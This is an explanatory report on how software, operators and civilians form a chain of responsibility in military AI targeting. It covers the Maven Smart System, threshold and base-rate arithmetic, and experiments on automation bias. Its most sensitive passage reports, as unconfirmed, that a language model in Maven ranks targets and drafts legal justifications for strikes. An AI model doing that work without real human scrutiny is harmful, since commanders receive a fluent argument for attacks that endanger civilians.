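# Human–machine–human interaction in military AI: how operators, software and affected civilians form a chain of responsibility

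## What the chain is and where the idea comes from

Human–machine–human interaction refers to what happens when armed forces use software to help choose whom or what to attack. Some people set up the software, others act on its output, and the resulting attacks affect civilians. Three researchers used the phrase in a 2024 article on the war in Gaza to draw attention to the people who carry out such attacks and the people who suffer them.

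An invented case shows how one decision passes through the chain. A data engineer loads a district's phone records into a program and marks the phones that belong to known fighters. Her subscriber list is eight months old. The program compares every other phone with the marked ones and gives each owner a score from 0 to 100. One man scores 91, mostly because he bought a second-hand phone whose previous owner belonged to an armed group. An analyst opens his file, sees the score and a list of calls, finds nothing that contradicts them, and sends the name on. A commander reads a one-page summary, where the score has become "high confidence", and approves a strike on the man's house that night. The strike destroys the home of the family next door, who share a wall with him, and kills a daughter. Nobody in the armed force wanted to attack a civilian or knew that the phone had changed hands.

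### Software that recommends, weapons that select

The program in this case is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and offers recommendations to people who decide on the use of force. A recommendation may be a score, as here, a ranked list or a proposed target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that such software can filter and flag information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a course of action. A single system may do one or all of these. The idea is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Earlier systems applied rules that programmers wrote out in formal logic, whereas the ones now in the news find statistical patterns across many sources of data.

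An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It matches its sensor readings against a target profile that people programmed in advance. A person may supervise it and be able to override it, but it can function without that person. It does not need AI either, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

With an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand what kind of thing to attack and the weapon selects the particular target, whereas with a decision-support system a person makes the particular decision. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it. The score of 91, by contrast, harms nobody until an analyst and a commander accept it and act on it. Blanchard and Bruun call this risk indirect, and they conclude that safeguards for decision-support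 systems must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. This protection depends on users being willing to do so, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequately checking it, makes them less likely to.

The same product can be both kinds of system, so the label has to depend on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which it supports a human operator who decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself.

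Both kinds of system have their place in the targeting cycle, the military sequence that runs from setting aims to assessing the result of an attack. Armed forces divide it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines, among them those of the US Air Force and NATO, into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals. Software has little direct part in this so far, although war games that use AI may influence the goals.
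2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Armed forces reportedly already use software here to nominate and rank targets, for example by picking out people whose daily patterns resemble those of suspects.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they locate the target and attack it. Decision-support systems can help to track a target at this point, and this is the only phase in which autonomous weapons operate.
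4. Staff assess the effects of the attack, sometimes with software that helps to estimate the damage.

In practice the phases overlap and staff move back and forth between them. Force is used on a target in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. Developers make some choices even earlier, when they set general types of target while designing a system. In the invented case, the engineer had already settled what a suspect looks like when she chose which phones to mark, before the commander gave the approval that looks like the moment of decision.

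The software is not harmful by nature, and it could also have warned the commander about the family next door instead of only supplying a wrong score. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) that is mainly about risks, acknowledges that such tools can improve situational awareness and in some cases help prevent violations of the law. Blanchard and Bruun mention a suggestion that software could map critical infrastructure and so improve estimates of how an attack would harm civilians.

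### From the human in the loop to the people on both sides

Much of the debate on military AI has focused on the "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. Bode (2025) sets out the usual terms in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A human in the loop has to authorise each use of force, either by considering specific targets or by choosing from a list. A human on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire on targets by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When humans are off the loop, nobody takes part in the process or oversees it, and the system is an autonomous weapon.

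Keeping a human in or on the loop has become a common answer to worries about automated decisions, both in the military and elsewhere. Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, doubts that it achieves much on its own. A person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, because rules that require a human in the loop typically ignore that person's skills and frailties, and how working with a machine affects their behaviour. Operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds to decide. Focusing on the last step also draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

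Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink (2024), in *Gaza War*, had made a related complaint in April 2024. They proposed looking at AI in war from the position of the officers who carry out the violence and the civilians who undergo it, rather than that of the people in power. Lauren Gould works at Utrecht University, Linde Arentze at the NIOD Institute for War, Holocaust and Genocide Studies, and Marijn Hoijtink at the University of Antwerp. Their article appeared in The Conversation, where academics write for the general public, and drew on press reports, disputed by the Israeli military, about Israeli targeting software. In the last paragraph, they wrote that AI systems can alter "the human-machine-human interactions", with officers merely approving the software's output and the software's use dehumanising the people under attack in unprecedented ways.

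They gave no definition, and their later uses vary a little. Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, a summary of articles that the three published in Dutch and Flemish magazines, places the interactions "in operational contexts". It also describes a method of starting from the harm to civilians and tracing the chain back through the officers who deploy a system to the companies and institutions that develop it. In a radio interview that Utrecht University summarises on a project site, Hoijtink spoke of the interaction "in targeting cycles" and linked it to faster warfare, less human control and wider destruction.

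Their paper "Tracing Algorithmic Harm", which the University of Antwerp lists in the journal *Critical Studies on Security* for 2026, extends this to the whole course of a military AI system. According to *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*, an Intelligence Explosion podcast episode with Gould, that course begins with innovation and design in technology companies, continues with deployment, with the American targeting programme Project Maven and Microsoft's cloud platform Azure as examples, and ends with the consequences for civilians. The 2024 article was mostly about officers and civilians, but the paper places companies at the start, so that an inquiry into a civilian's death can reach people who never served in the armed forces. All three authors belong to Utrecht University's research project *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, which also studies why such systems are developed, where armed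 forces use them, and how they affect civilians and accountability.

Few authors use the phrase "human–machine–human interaction". The idea is a way of looking at military AI rather than a tested model with agreed definitions. It does not predict, for instance, how often an analyst will reject a wrong recommendation, and no experiment could refute it.

It can also be read in two ways. It can describe a path, in which a decision passes from people through software and back to people, or a relation between operators and civilians that software alters. (An operator is anyone who reviews or acts on the software's output before an attack.) The 2024 sentence fits the relation better, because it refers to interactions that AI systems alter and then describes the two parties to them. Hoijtink's discussion of targeting cycles and the later paper's route from company to civilian fit the path.

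The choice of reading affects what an investigator would look for. In the invented case, an investigator who follows the path looks for where the error came in and finds the old subscriber list. One who examines the relation notices that the analyst knew the man only as a score and a list of calls, and that the man had no way to explain where he got his phone. A newer list would have removed the error without changing either of those facts. In this report, "chain" covers both readings and runs from the people who set a system up, through its output, to the people who act on it and the civilians affected.

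### Other descriptions of the same ground

Meaningful human control, the best known of the alternatives, is the standard that people should have real influence over the use of force and more than a formal power to approve it. Its advocates have not agreed on whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. Bode recounts that discussion of human control at first dealt chiefly with the last stage of targeting. The UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons uses a looser term, "human-machine interaction", and HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) examines what quality that interaction must have. Both terms cover the operator and the machine but give civilians no role, although protecting civilians is a large part of the reason for wanting control. An armed force could show how long its analysts spend on each file, and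 how many files they reject, without recording anything about the people in those files.

A wider approach spreads human judgment over a system's life. Bode describes models that include the people who research and develop a system, test it, use it, evaluate it afterwards, and reuse or retire it. These models include the data engineer, whom most discussions of the loop leave out. But everyone in them works for the armed force or its suppliers. The family next door might appear at the evaluation stage, in a damage report. The models don't include the man with the second-hand phone as someone who knew a fact that the engineer, the analyst and the commander all lacked.

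Bode's own term is "distributed agency". She claims that agency, the capacity to decide and act, lies in the interaction between people and software and cannot be understood by studying either alone. She contrasts this with the habit in American and British military planning of assigning people and machines the tasks each does best. Critics of that division point out that giving a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, such as the well-documented difficulty people have in staying vigilant. Bode proposes a spectrum of practices, some of which leave more room for human agency and others for the machine's. The invented analyst can reject the recommendation, but he sees only what the program shows him, so his work falls some way towards the machine end.

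Distributed agency covers many people and many connected systems at once, and it explains better than the other terms why a human approval can have so little influence. Bode mentions people under attack only in passing, citing the argument that they, like those who use force, may lose moral agency, the capacity to make ethical judgments and keep responsibility for one's choices.

Gould and her co-authors' phrase is less detailed than these three, with no standard for how much control is enough, no list of stages and no scale. Its advantage is that it includes civilians. They supply much of the data, their ordinary behaviour affects the scores, and they suffer the consequences of mistakes, so an account that ends with the commander's approval is incomplete.

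### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" has four senses that are easy to confuse when many people are involved in one attack. Causal contribution means having made a difference to the outcome. Duty means an obligation to act, for example to check a target before attacking it. Liability means being legally answerable, and blame means deserving moral criticism.

In the invented case, the engineer contributed causally because a current subscriber list would have lowered the man's score. The shopkeeper who sold him the phone also contributed causally, but nobody would blame the shopkeeper. Whether the engineer also failed in a duty depends on what her job required and what she knew about how her list was used. The commander had a duty to verify the target under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and he could have breached it even if the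 man had turned out to be a fighter. A state may be responsible for a strike even if no individual in its forces deserves much blame. An analyst who passes files on out of boredom may deserve blame without ever being condemned by a court.

The program made a difference too, perhaps the largest, but it has no duties and no court can try it. Bode notes that international law rests on human accountability and must be addressed to human beings. This helps clarify the claim, in the account from Utrecht University, that responsibility for harm passes to the technology or to its end users. A commander who points to the software may well be naming a cause, but he still has his own duty. An end user, however, is a person and can be blamed. Bode uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this danger, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Observers treat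 the human in the loop as the main moral decision-maker, although that person had little influence on the decision. The invented analyst is in this position because his name is on the file, although he has never seen the subscriber list.

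## How people and software together produce a recommended target

The data engineer's choice of which phones to mark is one of several choices people make before the software recommends a target. They choose the data, label examples, pick which features count as suspicious, set the threshold (the score above which the system marks someone or something as a possible target) and decide what the screen shows. A mistake in any of these choices can put a civilian on a list, and people further along the chain often can't see the mistake.

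Software developers do much of this work. According to the Just Security essay *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, they choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the training data, and design the operator's interface. The essay concerns autonomous weapons, but a decision-support system needs the same preparation. Commanders then decide whether to use the system and, if so, in which area, against which categories of target and for how long.

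### Choices that come before the first recommendation

Developers usually choose the software's data from what intelligence agencies and the armed force's own sensors can supply. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists maps, communications, biometric records, audio signals and satellite imagery among the possible inputs. Old data can be wrong about one person or building, as the engineer's subscriber list was, and an outdated record seems to have led to the strike on a school in Minab. If the data is unsuitable, the software can make errors about a whole category of people or objects. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the training data rather than the algorithm,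 according to Military Times.

A program that learns from examples needs people to label them, for instance by marking a shape as a truck or a phone as a fighter's. Military analysts or a contractor's staff typically do this. If they mislabel a truck, a colleague can look at the same image and correct it. The label "fighter" is harder to check because it rests on intelligence about a person's life. One wrong label also affects more than one person. Labeling a pharmacist's phone as a fighter's would raise the program's scores for everyone whose calls resemble the pharmacist's.

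Features are the measurable properties the software uses to calculate a score, such as how often a phone contacts marked phones. Developers choose which properties to include, and training sets how much each one counts, so nobody may have decided that buying a used phone should look suspicious. Properties that are common among fighters are often common among their relatives, doctors and shopkeepers too. Press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system, describe features with this problem. The resulting errors keep affecting the same kinds of people, and a second check against the same data will probably repeat them.

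A looser threshold misses fewer fighters but marks more civilians. It is less clear who sets the threshold. A developer may supply a default value and a commander may change it, much as commanders already limit a system to one area or a few hours. Nadibaidze and her colleagues note that without privileged access it is hard to identify the precise role of such software in any one use of force.

Developers usually design the screen, sometimes with the people who will use it. Just Security warns that a poor interface can overload operators or push them towards a particular outcome, and that some interfaces hide uncertainty. In the invented case, the analyst saw a score of 91. This score ranks the man against other phone owners. It does not necessarily mean there is a 91% chance that he is a fighter, just as the Air Force program's 90% did not mean that it was usually right. The commander then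 read "high confidence", which presented the ranking as a claim about the man. Both the analyst and the commander would have learned more from seeing the age of the subscriber list.

### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is the Maven Smart System, the software platform the US armed forces use to gather intelligence and plan attacks. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over soon afterwards. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 20,000 people reportedly used it in May 2025. By September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

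The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources. These can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Analysts used to consult separate systems for much of this, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

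In the Pentagon's demonstrations, an attack proceeds through the platform like this:

1. Image-recognition models find and label objects in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each possible target.
2. A user selects one of the boxes. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.
3. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other means of attack nearby, comparing how soon they could strike, their distance and their fuel.
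4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effects on the same screen.

Several organisations share the work of setting up the platform. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, produced the image-recognition models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managed the functions that handle text. A memo of March 2026 ordered oversight of the whole platform to move to that office. Defence contractors helped to train the models. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, reports that the first training material was thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University, describes how front-line Army users and technology companies developed the platform together in a series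 of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. If a yellow box is in the wrong place, the cause may lie with an agency, contractor or command whose staff never meet the person looking at the box.

The purpose of this process is speed. According to one assessment of the exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the work of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. Terrill writes that US officials say their forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war. CSIS also claims that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staff numbers, and supporting the claim about quality would require a count of mistakes.

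Maven has also contained a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write. The model, Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a partnership with Palantir that the companies announced in November 2024. According to CSIS, such a model lets analysts ask the system questions in plain English, work through uploaded documents, and look for patterns across thousands of image detections. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

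Military Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. CSIS describes neither function, so it would be unwise to treat them as established. If confirmed, they would matter a great deal, because a commander would receive both a recommendation and a fluent argument for accepting it, drawn from the same data.

The description may also be out of date. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude. Allowing this would have removed limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which model, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

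### How a threshold divides the risk

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 2,000 are fighters and 98,000 are civilians. An army uses a program to score everyone and can choose between two thresholds for marking someone as a fighter. The looser threshold finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 5% of the civilians, while the stricter one finds 60% and wrongly marks 0.5%.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
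|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |
| Civilians wrongly marked | 4,900 | 490 |
| Names on the list | 6,700 | 1,690 |
| Predictive value | about 27% | about 71% |

Each wrongly marked civilian is a false positive. Predictive value is the share of marks that are correct:

predictive value = correct marks ÷ (correct marks + false positives)

For the loose threshold, this is 1,800 ÷ 6,700, or about 27%. Nearly three out of four names on the list belong to civilians, even though the program wrongly marks only one civilian in twenty. Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1 in this city, so 5% of the civilians is far more people than 90% of the fighters.

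The same formula works for a population of any size. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the program marks, and *f* the share of civilians that it marks, then:

predictive value = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With the loose threshold, *s* is 0.9, *p* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.05, which gives 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or about 27% again. Developers have some control over *s* and *f*, since better data can raise *s* and lower *f*, but they have no control over *p*.

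When the army moves from the strict threshold to the loose one, it marks 600 more fighters and 4,410 more civilians, or more than seven civilians for each fighter. Only 12% of these extra names are correct, which the average over the whole list hides.

Whether the loose threshold is worth using depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the scores don't measure. Suppose the army regards missing a fighter as *m* times as bad as wrongly marking a civilian. The loose threshold is then the better choice only if 600 × *m* is greater than 4,410, so *m* must be above 7.35. A commander who chooses it from these two options for this screening acts as if missing one fighter were worse than wrongly marking seven civilians, even if nobody has explained the tradeoff to him.

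The two errors also harm different people. A fighter whom the army misses may later attack its soldiers or the population it defends. The civilians on the list bear the risk of a false positive, and they have no say in the threshold. An engineer who leaves the threshold at its default value divides the risk between these groups, perhaps without realizing it.

A mark is only a recommendation, so the loose threshold could be defended if analysts reliably removed the civilians before anyone attacked them. A false positive would then take up little more than an analyst's time, and there would be a good reason for the high value of *m*. But the loose list has four times as many names. At ten minutes a file, the analysts need about 280 hours for the strict list and over 1,100 for the loose one. Unless the army adds staff, the loose threshold leaves them less time for each file, even though it relies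 more on careful review.

### What an accuracy figure counts

"Accuracy" often means the share of all answers that are right, including the civilians whom the program correctly left unmarked. By that measure, the strict threshold is 98.7% accurate and the loose one is 94.9% accurate, although most of the people the loose one marks are civilians. A program that never marked anybody would find no fighters but would still be 98% accurate, more than the loose threshold.

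A program's reported accuracy depends on the population it is tested on as well as the measure used. If the army tried the loose threshold in a camp where half the people were fighters, about 95% of the marks would be correct. With the same program and threshold, only 3.5% would be correct in a region with 200 fighters among 100,000 people. Someone who had tested the program only in the camp could accurately report 95% and still badly mislead a commander in the region.

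The public figures for Maven leave much of this open. They concern its image-recognition models, and they vary widely:

- About 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* passes this on from the news site Defense One. Shabibi dates the models' introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, so the figure is probably from around then.
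- Below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%, for the first generation of models. This comes from Manson's book of 2026, by way of Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation on a news website.
- About 60% overall, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in 2026, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

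CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. The models may therefore perform better today than the 2024 numbers suggest.

Even for 2024, the 60% figure is ambiguous. It could mean that the software found 60% of the real objects and missed four in ten, or that 60% of its labels were correct and four in ten were wrong. Under the first reading, the rate of false alarms is unknown. The comparison with analysts is useful if both looked at the same images, but it doesn't give the error rate of an analyst who works with the software, which is how the armed forces use it.

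None of these figures measures whether the person in the picture was a lawful target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

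In a test of object recognition, this detection would count as a success because the object was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was about who was inside, and a model could get better at detecting vehicles without getting better at identifying their occupants.

### Software that looks for civilians

The same techniques can help find people whom an attack should spare. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that Palantir demonstrated in June 2025. When someone proposes a target, the software searches a circle around it for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians gather. It always checks the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian facilities. Since that list can be out of date, users can add other sources, such as phone locations, recent photographs, and reports from journalists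 or aid workers. An optional AI tool reads this material and also looks for civilians who are only passing through the area. A targeting officer confirms or rejects what it finds.

There is a good argument for such a tool. Much of what outsiders know about civilian life in a war zone is in PDFs, videos and social media posts that a targeting team has no time to go through by hand. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve armed forces' record on civilian harm, for example by accounting for local terrain and building materials in damage estimates. In the invented case, a search around the man's house would have revealed the family next door only if some source placed them there.

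But people set up this software too. The user chooses the radius, the extra sources and the number of checks, and each choice can cause the software to miss civilians. Phone-location data, for example, will miss small children and anyone whose phone is off. Unlike in the screening example, the dangerous error here is a missed detection, because the commander is then told that an occupied building is clear. A false alarm delays an attack. If 300 of 1,000 proposed buildings contain civilians and the software detects them in 80% of those 300, it will miss 60 occupied buildings.

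A clear result may also encourage attacks that would otherwise have waited. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who welcomes such tools, told the magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The article presents faster assurance as a benefit. But it might also lead to so many more attacks that more civilians die in total, even if each attack is safer. Spink sees a tension between the speed of AI and the time it takes to assess who is present. Deptula would not use these tools against an invasion force in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day.

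The evidence in favour of the tool consists of this demonstration and the opinions of people who know the field. The few available measurements cover Maven as a whole and are unfavourable. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Bot Mutiny, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before the software arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

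The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed around 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate, about 0.52 deaths per strike. Neither increase proves that Maven was the cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and dropped a rule that required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Still, one would expect a system designed to find more targets faster to lead to more strikes.

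Responding to the investigation, Palantir's spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures concern models that Maven's developers built to find targets, so they do not refute that claim as it applies to the newer civilian-detection software. To test that software, an armed force would have to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules of engagement, and have someone outside the force count the dead. The Pentagon rarely discloses even which strikes used AI.

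## Why operators accept or reject a recommendation

When the hypothetical analyst opened the man's file, he saw the score of 91 first, so he read the list of calls already knowing that the program had flagged the man. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull people's later estimates towards it, even when they know the figure may be wrong. Without the score, the same calls might have looked like those of anyone with a large family.

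Next, the analyst looked for evidence against the score. His screen showed only the calls, which came from the same phone records as the score and so were unlikely to contradict it. He needed a separate source, such as a newer subscriber list or someone who knew the man, to discover that the phone had changed hands.

Whether an analyst checks a recommendation against a separate source depends on his workload. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect that AI could scan a wide area in seconds and produce thousands of possible targets for analysts to verify. Every minute an analyst spent on one target would delay the rest, and a vehicle might drive away in the meantime. Reviews of about 20 seconds, which journalists have reported from Gaza, would leave no time to check a separate source.

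Operators also face consequences for disagreeing. An analyst may only have to press a button to accept a recommendation, but may have to explain a rejection to a superior who has seen the score. If he rejects a target who is a real fighter and later kills soldiers, his decision is on record, whereas the mistake of approving a civilian as a target may never come to light. The consequences differ in other jobs. An analyst with a list of houses can put a file aside, but an air-defence crew that holds its fire may be the missile's target.

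A whole organisation can make it hard for people to disagree with its software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Users of the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves than that the software was wrong.

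In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish set out a NATO team's six conditions for human control, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. An operator needs freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour.

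### When following the machine is a mistake

Operators can make three mistakes with machine advice. The invented analyst acted on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A commander makes this error if he attacks an occupied building because the software found no civilians there. Staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch errors before the strike in Minab ran the same risk. Automation bias can produce both errors. The third mistake is rejecting correct advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to do this despite good evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

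A bad outcome does not prove that the operator relied on the machine too much. Suppose that someone is either a fighter or a civilian, that the operator's own judgment is right with probability *c* and the machine's with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the machine is:

*q* × (1 − *c*) ÷ (*q* × (1 − *c*) + *c* × (1 − *q*))

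If the operator's accuracy *c* is 0.7 and the machine's accuracy *q* is 0.9, the machine is right in about 79% of their disagreements. The operator should accept its answer, although he will then be wrong in about one disagreement out of five. If *q* is only 0.5, the machine is right in 30% of disagreements, and he should keep his own answer. In general, he should switch only when *q* is greater than *c*, so he can rely on the machine too much either by overrating it or by underrating himself.

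This rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If killing a civilian is worse than missing a fighter, the operator should require stronger evidence to accept advice to attack than to accept advice to hold back. To apply the rule, the operator also needs to know how accurate the machine is for the population at hand. If the analyst and the program both rely on the old subscriber list, their judgments are not independent, and his agreement adds almost nothing to the score.

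### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Operators estimate *q* partly from experience. If a program is wrong in one file out of 200, an analyst who checks every file thoroughly will usually spend the whole day confirming that the program was right. He then has good reason to check less, which makes him less likely to notice the wrong file when it arrives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

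More accurate software can be safer overall even when its reviewers relax. If a program is wrong in 10% of files and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, errors remain in 2% of files. If a better program is wrong in only 1% of files but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 30% of the errors, errors remain in 0.7%. An armed force that counted only the remaining errors would not notice that its reviewers were catching a smaller share, which is one reason to measure the reviewers' contribution separately.

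The errors that remain are the hardest to learn from, because nobody has noticed them. If 30% of a program's marks are wrong and the armed force discovers one error in ten, the program will appear 97% correct.

### What the experiments found

The highest rates of deference come from a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself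 as fallible, but its answers were random.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Participants reversed their answers nearly as often for a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box (65.1%) as for a humanlike robot that talked (67.9%), so the robot's manner explains little of the effect.

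These participants considered their own judgment before deferring to the robot. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100 beforehand, against 49 for those who changed it. Participants were also less willing to give up an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they were easier to talk out of an attack than into one. Someone who is nearly guessing should defer to an adviser who does better than chance, but participants wrongly believed that the robot did. The online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

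The task was very different from targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were not recruited for military experience, and they had no second source to consult. They also never learned whether they had been right, though this may be realistic. Some armed forces have assumed that the people they killed were combatants unless someone proved otherwise, and an operator whose feedback relies on that assumption will overrate the machine.

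In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time, counting rounds in which the opinion matched their first answer.

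Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied experience with AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and use. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% in the middle of the scale, and 16% at the top. They conclude that people with no background in AI are wary of it, that people with a little overestimate it, and that the most experienced are better at judging when to rely on it. But the differences are small, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the scale probably represents few participants. The switching rate also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate does not always mean better judgment.

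Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all five.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. When AI advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was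 right.

The result is evidence against the idea that military people are especially prone to automation bias, but weaker evidence for the explanation Kahn and colleagues favour, that the cadets' training protected them. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the same as guessing. Yet neither practice score nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice in an analysis that controlled for group. Something else about the cadets may have protected them. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries.

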